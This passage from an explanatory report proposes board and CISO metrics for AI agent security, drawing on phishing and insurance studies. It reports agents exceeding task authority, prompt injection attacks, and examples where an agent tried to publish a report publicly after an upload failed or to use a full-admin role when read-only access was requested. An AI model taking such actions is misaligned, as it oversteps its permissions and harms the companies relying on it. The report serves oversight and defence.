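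These five incidents can't show how often a bad reading comes before a loss, because they are all cases where something went wrong and somebody wrote about it. They leave out companies that noticed a rise in unauthorised actions, removed the agent's access and lost nothing. They also leave out companies that had terrible indicators but no losses. The incidents do show that a company can have three green indicators and still be unsafe.

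### Training completed, emails clicked

Security teams had this problem long before they used AI agents. Many companies report the share of staff who have completed training on phishing, which uses fraudulent emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. The figure is easy to collect and can reach 100%. A large trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, tested whether the training works.

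In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees, randomly divided into five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw training, which was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and took the form of a page to read or an interactive exercise.

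Training reduced the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The separate annual security course didn't seem to help either, since whether employees clicked was not significantly related to how recently they had completed it.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating their email password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. That 29-point gap is 17 times the effect of the training. A hospital could therefore make its staff appear much better at spotting phishing by switching from the holiday email to the password one. Results from planted test injections likewise depend on which injections are chosen.

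Employees who finished the interactive training were 19% less likely to fail later. But the researchers assigned the training at random and employees chose whether to finish it, so those who did may already have been more careful with email. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page.

The trial measured clicks on fake emails, not money or records lost, so it did not measure harm either. It is still much stronger evidence than anything available on agents, because random assignment rules out the explanation that careful departments both train more and click less. It also suggests a concern about identity coverage. "Training completed" shows only that an employee reached the end of a course, and "owner named" shows only that someone filled in a box. Either can happen without changing how people respond when something suspicious arrives.

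The researchers tested common forms of training at one organisation, so their results don't show that training is worthless everywhere, and better training might do better. Still, a board that had watched the training completion rate for years would have learned almost nothing about how many of its staff would click.

### Controls that do go with fewer claims

Some older indicators track harm better. Insurers ask applicants about their security and later pay their claims, so they can compare companies' security practices with their losses.

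In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. The strongest result was for hardening, which means switching off functions and services that a system doesn't need. Companies that did this were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that did not. Companies that fixed serious software flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have one.

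Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, was less effective than its reputation suggests. It helped only when a company required it for all remote access, administrators' accounts and sensitive data, and even then it reduced the likelihood of a successful attack by a factor of only about 1.4. A company that protected most of its logins could report high coverage and still be breached through an unprotected one.

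Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' systems from the internet, gets a similar result without relying on questionnaires. According to its *2024 Cyber Claims Report*, policyholders with one type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. This is a good indicator because it's specific, the insurer can check it, and the policyholder can act on it the same week.

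*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews studies of this kind from universities and industry. Reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach was consistently the most effective measure, and fixing flaws quickly came second. Woods and Seymour also conclude that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has it. This favours stricter tests of identity coverage, such as whether credentials are short-lived and limited to the task, over a yes-or-no percentage.

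These insurance studies are observational. A company that fixes flaws within a week probably also has more money, more staff and better backups, any of which could explain some of the difference in claims. Applicants filling in questionnaires want a cheap policy, so they have a reason to overstate their security. By Goodhart's law, their answers may also become less informative as insurers rely on them more. Marsh McLennan and Coalition both sell security services alongside insurance, so they benefit when customers take the findings seriously.

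An indicator can also be good enough for an insurer but not for a board. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) used 258 signs visible from outside an organisation, such as misconfigured servers and spam from its network, to forecast which organisations would have a security incident. The forecasts correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't.

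Suppose 2% of companies have a serious incident in a given year, and a forecast correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 companies, it would flag 180 of the 200 that have an incident and 980 of the 9,800 that don't. A flagged company would have about a 16% chance of an incident, compared with 0.2% for an unflagged one. An insurer could use that difference to set prices. The directors of a flagged company should take it seriously too, but about five times out of six they will see no serious incident that year, and they may wrongly conclude that the indicator was broken.

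The controls associated with fewer claims resemble parts of the agent indicators. Removing powerful permissions that an agent never uses is a kind of hardening, and a limit on how long an agent can go unmapped is similar to a deadline for fixing flaws. It's reasonable to guess that these measures would predict agent losses better than the headline percentages do, but nobody has compared them with claims.

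### Has anyone done this for agents?

No published study appears to have linked an agent indicator to later harm at real companies. The simulation of hospital agents by Prakash and colleagues is the closest in design, but its incidents were invented. Tests of how often models follow injected instructions or exceed their task measure the models' behaviour. They don't show whether companies with better indicator readings lose less.

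A proper study would have to be large. Suppose 2% of companies with high identity coverage have a serious agent incident in a year, and 4% of those with low coverage do. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this doubling, researchers would need about 1,140 companies in each group. All the companies would have to calculate coverage the same way, which they don't do now, and report their losses honestly.

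Insurers are in the best position to test whether these indicators track harm. They already have thousands of customers, a questionnaire and a reason to pay for accurate records of losses. If they added a few well-defined questions about agents, they could probably have a first answer within a couple of years, although agents may have changed a good deal by then.

### In defence of indicators that don't predict

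Serious losses are too rare at any one company to be its board's only guide. The fictional company has about one completed unauthorised effect a year. If a new control halved the true rate, the company would need roughly 47 years of data from before the change and another 47 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The board therefore also has to track more frequent events, even if their connection with harm is uncertain.

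Indicators may also fail to predict harm because people act on them. If a review finds that the chatbot can export every support case, and someone removes the permission, nobody can use it to steal the data and the warning looks like a false alarm. This explanation can excuse any indicator, so a company that relies on it should be able to list the changes it made because of a reading. If two years of monthly reports led to no changes, the indicators weren't preventing harm.

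The better argument for these indicators is that they can speed up the response. How much that helps depends on how quickly the loss builds up. The victim of the stolen AI keys was losing about $125,000 an hour, so taking an hour instead of ten minutes to find out whose key it was would have added about $100,000 to the loss. At Cloudflare, the main export took three minutes, which was too fast for any register of owners to have helped save the data.

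Records still matter after a theft like that. Cloudflare had to disconnect every outside product from Salesforce, issue new keys for each, search the stolen text for customers' secrets and tell the customers. It began its full investigation on 25 August and finished notifying customers on 2 September. A company that doesn't know which products are connected, or who uses them, would presumably need much longer, giving the thief more time to try the stolen keys elsewhere.

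In such a week, though, the register itself helps, not the percentage calculated from it. The percentage is useful if it makes people keep the register complete and correct. Revocation drills can show whether it does, by testing whether staff shut an agent down faster at 95% coverage than they did at 70%.

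## What should the monthly report contain?

The three indicators don't show what agents have done without authority, or how quickly anyone could stop them. A monthly report needs metrics of harm and response beside them, and these seven cover most of what a board could act on:

| Metric | Formula | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed unauthorised effects | Count, by severity | Payment, customer and production systems, matched to task records | Misses effects that nobody has noticed |
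| Near misses | Count of potentially severe actions that the last control, or luck, stopped | Logs of blocked actions; staff reports | Falls if people stop reporting |
| Money lost and customers affected | Total before and after recovery; number of customers | Accounts, complaints | Some losses surface months later |
| Time to stop an agent | Time of its last action − time of the order to stop | Drills and incidents | Covers only agents the company knows |
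| Time to revoke its credentials | Time when the last system refuses them − time of the order | Attempts to use the key after the order | Leaves out keys that nobody revokes |
| Independent approval | Irreversible actions that need it ÷ all irreversible actions | Action logs | Counts approvals that nobody thought about |
| High-impact agents tested | Agents tested in the past quarter and unchanged since ÷ all high-impact agents | Test records, change log | An easy test counts as much as a hard one |

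The records that OpenAI recommends for tracing each action to its effect would supply most of the data.

### Effects, near misses and losses

The monthly report should grade incidents by severity, so that a duplicate calendar entry doesn't count the same as a deleted database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about its coding agent, describes grading agents' actions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Anthropic also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which is worth copying because a wrong deletion ordered by an employee needs a different fix from one the agent chose itself.

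Three grades are enough for a board. The report could grade an effect as minor if staff reversed it within a day and it affected no outsiders, severe if it cost more than $25,000, affected more than 100 customers or stopped a critical system, and significant if it fell in between. The board should approve these thresholds beforehand so that management can't raise them after a bad month.

At the fictional company, agents took 30 actions outside their tasks' authority in a month, and controls blocked 28. The other two are completed unauthorised effects. (No attacker was involved. The one effect a year from injected text, in the earlier example, is additional.)

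Most of the 28 blocked actions weren't near misses. If a routine rule refused a $40 payment, the company was never close to a serious loss. Anthropic gives three better examples of near misses from its own use of the agent. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, but the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked all three.

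Near misses shouldn't have a target, because the easiest way to lower the count is to stop reporting them. Wendy Nather, a longtime CISO, argues in CSO Online's *Boards don’t need cyber metrics — they need risk signals* (2026) that boards should hear about near misses and changed assumptions even when nobody can count them. Directors will probably learn more from a few sentences on the month's worst near miss than from the count.

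### When has an agent really stopped?

Stopping an agent doesn't revoke its credentials, and revoking them doesn't halt work already under way, so each needs its own clock.

Many companies don't know either time. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people and found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour. But in the fuller results released in May, only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly (ISACA, 2026). So at least 20% of respondents believed they could halt a system within an hour without having such a process.

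The report should record each attempt to stop an agent as stopped, not stopped or cannot tell, because a team that hears nothing more from an agent may record it as stopped. Suppose the invoice agent has scheduled a bank payment for Friday. On Wednesday the security team cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the program has exited. The bank still pays on Friday. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the same three results and reports a small set of tests of this problem. An already scheduled action still went through when Zhu and Wang cancelled the task, and also when they blocked only new authority. It failed only when they also put a block on the system that would carry it out.

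The revocation clock can also end too early if it stops when a system confirms that it received the revocation. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways, the checkpoints that decide whether an agent's request goes through. They sent each revocation to two receivers, which were supposed to pass it on to four gateways each, then cut one receiver's connection to its gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the revocation, but 112 of the next 225 calls still went through and took effect. Because the researchers chose which connection to cut, the 50% isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails at real companies. In a drill, someone should keep trying the key on every system until all of them refuse it.

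An average revocation time also leaves out keys that nobody has revoked. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). A company could have a median revocation time of 20 minutes and still have a working key that has been public for four years, so the report should show the age of the oldest unrevoked leaked key.

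The acceptable time for stopping an agent depends on what the agent can do. If it can make 200 payments an hour of up to $10,000 each, it can use up a $50,000 daily cap in 90 seconds. Stopping it after 15 minutes would save none of that day's $50,000, though it would save the next day's. A lower cap would limit losses from this agent more than a faster response would.

### Approvals that mean something

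The report should give the percentage of irreversible actions that need approval, rather than the percentage of all actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, although an AI model made these classifications and couldn't see the customers' full systems. If the same share applied at the fictional company, 4,800 of its 600,000 monthly actions would be irreversible. The company could require approval for everything except those 4,800 and truthfully report that 99.2% of its actions need approval.

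*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a list for deciding which actions count as irreversible. It includes moving funds, regulatory filings and changes to access rights, and classes messages to customers as hard to reverse. The paper is a working draft from people at the non-profit MLCommons and elsewhere, including Hsu, who once ran a US bank regulator.

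Requiring approval doesn't help much if people approve everything. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. In a study for Anthropic, a research vendor replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real employees would.

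People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who decided case by case approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the prompts showed them, or 40%. The gap between refusing 60% and refusing 14% suggests that a company can't use a figure from someone else's study. It has to plant bad requests in its own approval queue, intercept them before they do harm, and count how many its approvers refuse.

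Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests. They would also examine how long approvers take and how often they edit or refuse requests, and reclassify an agent as more autonomous if approvers accept its requests reflexively.

Approvers' workload matters too. If 4,320 of the 4,800 irreversible actions need approval, that is about 200 per working day, or 100 for each of two approvers. Fixed rules could handle many of these. For example, a payment system could refuse any account missing from the supplier records. Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may also help. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests.

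### The board's page

This sample report covers a quarter, since the board meets quarterly, and shows each month separately. A dagger (†) marks figures invented for this page. The March figures without a dagger come from earlier examples.

| Line and definition | January, February, March | Limit | Owner | Decision for the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed unauthorised effects | 1†, 3†, 2 (both significant†, none severe†) | No severe effects | Chief operating officer | None |
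| Near misses: potentially severe actions with no other control left | 4†, 2†, 3† | None; a note describes the worst | CISO | None |
| Money lost before recovery; customers affected | $0†, $2,100†, $18,000† ($6,000 after recovery†); 1 customer in March† | $25,000 a month | Chief financial officer | None |
| High-impact agents with their own identity and an owner | 20†, 23†, 25 of 40 | All 40 | CISO | Suspend the other 15, or accept a possible loss of $750,000 a day until May? |
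| All agents with their own identity and an owner | 96%†, 96%†, 95% of known agents (399 of 420); 60%†, 63%†, 66.5% of estimated agents (399 of about 600) | No known agent unmapped for more than seven days | CISO | Pay for a search of staff laptops? |
| Slowest stop in the monthly drill | 19†, 12†, 9† minutes | 15 minutes | Head of security operations | None |
| Slowest revocation in the drill, until every system refuses the key | 5†, 4†, 3† hours | 1 hour | Head of identity | Pay for faster revocation, or lower the payment caps? |
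| Irreversible actions that need independent approval | 86%†, 88%†, 90%† (4,320 of 4,800†); approvers refused 11 of 20 planted bad requests in March† | 100%; 18 of 20 | Chief operating officer | Accept the gap until July, or take these actions away from agents? |
| High-impact agents tested in the past quarter and unchanged since | 31†, 33†, 28 of 40† | All 40 | Head of security testing | Delay the next model upgrade until the tests catch up? |

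If the board has asked for all three indicators, the report can put injection alerts and excessive usage in a note at the foot of the page, since neither figure requires a decision. The note would state that analysts confirmed 90 injection attacks among 10,089 alerts and that 500 of 50,000 runs exceeded the consumption limit.

The page has no overall score or colour. Hsu and colleagues reject composite scores because a good average can hide one critical failure. Here, small losses and faster drills would raise an average of the nine lines, making it easy to overlook the 15 high-impact agents that nobody has mapped.

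The report needs to explain why the number of tested agents fell from 33 to 28. Staff tested 34 agents during the quarter, but six of them have since received a new model. Hsu and colleagues would void an earlier result after a model change that could alter the agent's behaviour, a new kind of action, wider access, the removal of a critical control, or a change of owner. Under that rule, a company that often upgrades its agents will struggle to stay at 40 of 40, and directors may reasonably conclude that it is upgrading faster than it can test.

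### The CISO's version

The CISO needs to know where each problem is and what to do about it.

| Subject | Detail for March | What the CISO does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 408 agents have an owner; 399 of them also have their own identity; 210 of those have short-lived, limited credentials; 126 of those are fully traceable. The oldest unmapped agent has waited 41 days† | Maps the 15 high-impact agents first |
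| Injection | 10,089 alerts on 1,000,000 items, 90 of them real. The detector flagged 270 of 300 planted tests†. Nobody changed its threshold† | Looks for patterns in the 30 tests it missed |
| Usage | 500 of 50,000 runs above the consumption limit, the costliest at $2,300†. 30 actions outside the task's authority, 28 of them blocked. 90 powerful permissions unused | Removes the 90 permissions; investigates the costliest run |
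| Stop and revoke | Median stop of 3 minutes†. 2 of 10 keys still worked after an hour†, both on the payment gateway† | Fixes the payment gateway |
| Approvals | Median decision time of 4 seconds†; 2% refused† | Moves routine approvals to fixed rules |
| Tests | 5 of the 28 agents with a current test failed it† | Restricts those 5 until they pass |
| Data quality | 3 agents sent no logs for part of the month† | Treats those agents' results as unknown |

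The board's page leaves out the stages of identity coverage, the detector's settings, approval times and the names of individual agents. A list of unmapped agents that can each pay out $50,000 a day would also be useful to a thief, which is a good reason to keep it out of widely circulated papers. MIT's *A Tool to Help Boards Measure Cyber Resilience* supports a short page. Its research compared what security executives report with what directors need, and concluded that technical and organisational metrics, such as phishing exercise results, don't help boards do their job.

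The board's page should include a detail when the headline figure would mislead without it. It includes the planted requests because approvers missed nine of the 20 bad ones, and directors who saw only that 90% of irreversible actions need approval could be falsely reassured.

### Questions for each number

"Of how many?", "Who checked?" and "What changed in the definition?" apply to every line. Each number also has a question of its own:

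| Number | Question | An answer that should worry the board |
|---|---|---|
| 2 completed effects | How would we have heard about a third? | "The agent would have reported it." |
| 3 near misses | What would have happened if that control had failed? | "It never has." |
| $18,000 lost | Which costs are missing? | "We only count payments." |
| 25 of 40 high-impact agents | Who decided that only 40 are high-impact? | "The teams that run them." |
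| 399 of about 600 agents | Where haven't we looked? | "The estimate covers everything." |
| 9 minutes to stop | Did the team know the drill was coming? | "We ran it during their weekly meeting." |
| 3 hours to revoke | What stopped the clock? | "The system confirmed that it got the message." |
| 90% need approval | How many requests did approvers refuse? | "They haven't needed to refuse any." |
| 28 of 40 tested | How many failed? | "We report completed tests." |

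If management reports zero, directors should find out which records would have shown a higher number. Crone (2026), in *Five questions your board will ask about AI risk*, advises CISOs not to claim they can detect something unless they can describe the data that would reveal it. Crone's employer, Expel, sells detection services, but the advice would also stop a vendor's customers from overstating what they can detect.

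Among other questions, PwC suggests asking about the most significant issue management has dealt with since the last meeting and how management resolved it. This question has no number attached, and it gives the CISO a chance to raise something that isn't in the report.

### Who checks the figures

A company could mark each line of its report with one of three levels of evidence described by Hsu and colleagues. At the lowest level, the company has compiled the claim from its own documents and settings. At the middle level, the company has tested the claim. At the highest level, a qualified outsider has tested it. If parts of a claim have different levels, the lowest applies to the whole claim.

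By this standard, the figure of 399 mapped agents is only a claim, because it comes from the register, and the drill times are self-tested. Internal audit can improve on both because it is independent of the security team, although Hsu and colleagues would want an outside firm for the highest level. PwC accepts either internal audit or a third party for high-risk systems.

Internal audit's job is to check the figures, and it can't do that well if it also produces them. It should recalculate a few from the original records, confirm that definitions haven't changed, and run some unannounced drills. It should also choose its own samples, because a security team asked to supply 20 agents for inspection will probably pick good ones.

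An auditor who picks agents from the register can check whether its entries are true, but not whether any agents are missing. To check the two completed effects, the auditor should instead start with the bank's records and customer systems, pick actions that took effect, and trace each back to a task and an approval. An action the auditor can't trace may be a third completed effect.

A clean audit sample, like a clean set of injection tests, doesn't prove that there are no problems. If the auditor traces 300 of the month's 4,800 irreversible actions and finds nothing wrong, up to about 46 of the others could still be unauthorised. It's better to check every payment above, say, $5,000 and a random sample of the rest, because missing an unauthorised $40 payment matters much less.

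Checking also takes time. George Tsantes, an adviser at Newport, told CSO Online that it was shocking how long companies spend "proving themselves instead of actually doing things". Auditing every line every month would make that worse. Auditing two or three lines a quarter, chosen without notice, would cover the page in about a year and still give people a reason to keep every line accurate.

### Agents that vendors run

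When a vendor runs the agents, the company must still decide who may use them, what data they can reach and which actions need approval. OpenAI divides responsibility this way and makes the vendor responsible for protecting any credentials it stores. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, likewise recommends giving outside AI systems as much attention as internal ones (*AI governance auditing explained*, 2026).

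The customer's configuration determines the risk, so the customer has to test it even when the vendor supplies a certificate or test report. Hsu and colleagues accept such reports as evidence, but point out that a product with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with working credentials in a live one.

Contracts should therefore require the vendor to provide:

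- a monthly list of the agents running for the company, with the person who set up each one;
- records of each action and its effect, which the company can match with its own systems;
- notice before the vendor changes a model or adds a tool;
- permission to plant test injections and run drills;
- proof that every system has refused a revoked key;
- notice of a breach within a fixed number of hours.

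The last of these would have mattered to Cloudflare, which heard about the Drift theft six days after the intruder copied its support cases.

Some vendors will refuse to join the revocation drill, particularly if the customer is small. If a vendor that runs 14 of the company's 40 high-impact agents refuses, the company should report the slowest revocation time for the other 26 and "unknown" for the 14. Leaving out the 14 would make the least transparent vendor look like the safest.

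Directors should also know how many agents depend on the same vendor. *Board-Level Cybersecurity Metrics* (Williamson, Higgins and Sanna, 2026), part of a handbook for directors, suggests considering a second provider if one dominates. Hsu and colleagues warn of a related problem with shared platforms, where one compromised tool or overly broad set of permissions can affect every agent at once. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal this problem.

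### Should every figure be in dollars?

Nakash (2026), in *CISO Board Report Template*, would cut any metric without a dollar value and a decision attached. Mike Hamilton, the chief technology officer of Pisces International, similarly told CSO Online that "the board only cares about money". Williamson and colleagues want management to report how often the main cyber risks are likely to occur and their financial impact. Richard Bejtlich, a strategist at the security company Corelight, disagrees with Hamilton. Bejtlich thinks everyone understands time, and that boards can follow operational figures if someone explains the consequences.

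A dollar figure helps directors compare agents with the company's other risks, but a bad conversion is worse than none. Nakash, a co-founder of the security vendor Reco, offers this formula:

exposure = records that AI tools can read × $160 + $670,000 if the company has unapproved AI

Both amounts come from IBM's research on breach costs. If the fictional company's agents can read 500,000 customer records, its exposure is $80.67 million, assuming a thief takes every record. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is about $800,000. A control that costs $1 million a year would therefore cost more than the loss it could be expected to prevent, even though it would look cheap next to the formula's $80.67 million.

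The formula also leaves out payments, so an agent that can send $50,000 a day but reads no customer records adds nothing to the total. Finding 179 of the company's 180 missing agents wouldn't lower the total, but declaring that none are missing would lower it by $670,000.

Multiplying frequency by loss is better, as long as the report shows the uncertainty. Injected text causes about one completed effect a year at the company. A single event in a year is consistent with a true average of between one in 40 years and five or six a year. If each event involved a high-impact agent and went unnoticed for one to five days, it would cost $50,000 to $250,000. The expected loss is then between about $1,300 and $1.4 million a year.

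Even a range that wide is enough for some decisions. A board that would tolerate $50 million a year needs no more precision. A board that would tolerate $500,000 can't tell whether it is over the limit, but it could cut the daily cap to $15,000, which would lower the top of the range to about $420,000.

The specimen gives dollar figures for actual losses and for what the 15 unmapped agents could pay out, because both come from payment records or enforced caps. It reports drill times, approvals and test results in their own units. Converting those to dollars would mean guessing how much an hour's delay or a failed test will cost, and directors would then debate the guess.

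### Do agents need their own indicators?

Bernard Brantley, Corelight's CISO, told CSO Online that AI metrics shouldn't differ from a company's standard ones. Brantley thinks AI makes familiar problems, such as break-ins and data theft, happen faster and on a larger scale. Adding fewer new metrics would also keep the report shorter, and directors could compare this year's losses with those from before the company had agents.

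Hsu and colleagues think companies need evidence specific to their agents. Most existing frameworks assess how a company manages risk in general, and none specifies how to state and test what a particular agent may do. In April 2026, US bank regulators also left agents out of their guidance on managing model risk. Hsu and colleagues propose a profile that would state each agent's autonomy, setting, permitted and prohibited actions, and controls. There is no evidence yet that companies using it lose less.

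Surveys don't settle the dispute. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even if the figure is right, a company could record these violations under an existing metric for misuse of access.

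The best reason to report agents separately from employees is that a combined figure can hide failures with agents. Suppose a company removed access on time for 980 of 1,000 departing employees, or 98%. It also had to revoke 20 agents' keys and was late with 10. The combined rate is 990 out of 1,020, or 97%. That is only one point below the employee rate, so a director would not see that half of the agents' keys were revoked late.

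That problem calls for a breakdown rather than a new indicator. Losses, incidents and revocation times can stay in the company's ordinary security report, with agents on a separate line. Agents need their own metrics where the ordinary ones have no equivalent. For example, an agent's model can be replaced overnight, which has no parallel among employees, so the company has to track whether its tests of the agent are still valid. It also needs a metric for how well people review agents' requests, because few existing reports would show this.

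### A company with four agents

Percentages are not very useful for a company with four agents, because one unmapped agent lowers coverage from 100% to 75%. Williamson and colleagues recommend adjusting the depth of reporting to the organisation's size. A company this small can list its agents instead of reporting the indicators. All the details are invented.

| Agent | Worst it can do before a person or fixed rule stops it | Owner | Last drill | Unchanged since last test? | Problems this month |
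|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Pay out $5,000 a day | Office manager | March; stopped in 6 minutes, key dead in 20 | Yes | Paid one supplier twice; got $310 back |
| Customer email | Send one customer's details to another | Head of sales | Never | No; new model in March | None known |
| Bookkeeping | Delete entries made since last night's backup | Accountant | February; stopped in 4 minutes, key dead in 15 | Yes | None known |
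| Meeting notes | Show confidential notes to all staff | Founder | January; stopped in 2 minutes, key dead in 5 | Yes | None known |

The customer email agent clearly needs attention first, since it has a new model and nobody has ever practised switching it off.

The company can look for missing agents by talking to every employee and checking card statements for AI subscriptions. Drilling one agent a month would test each of the four agents three times a year. Because the company has no internal auditor, someone who doesn't run an agent could trace ten payments a month from the bank statement back to an invoice, and an outside accountant could repeat the check once a year.

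A company this small probably can't negotiate a vendor's contract, but it can usually choose what to connect. If the email agent's vendor won't provide records of what the agent sent, the company can have the agent draft replies and a person send them.
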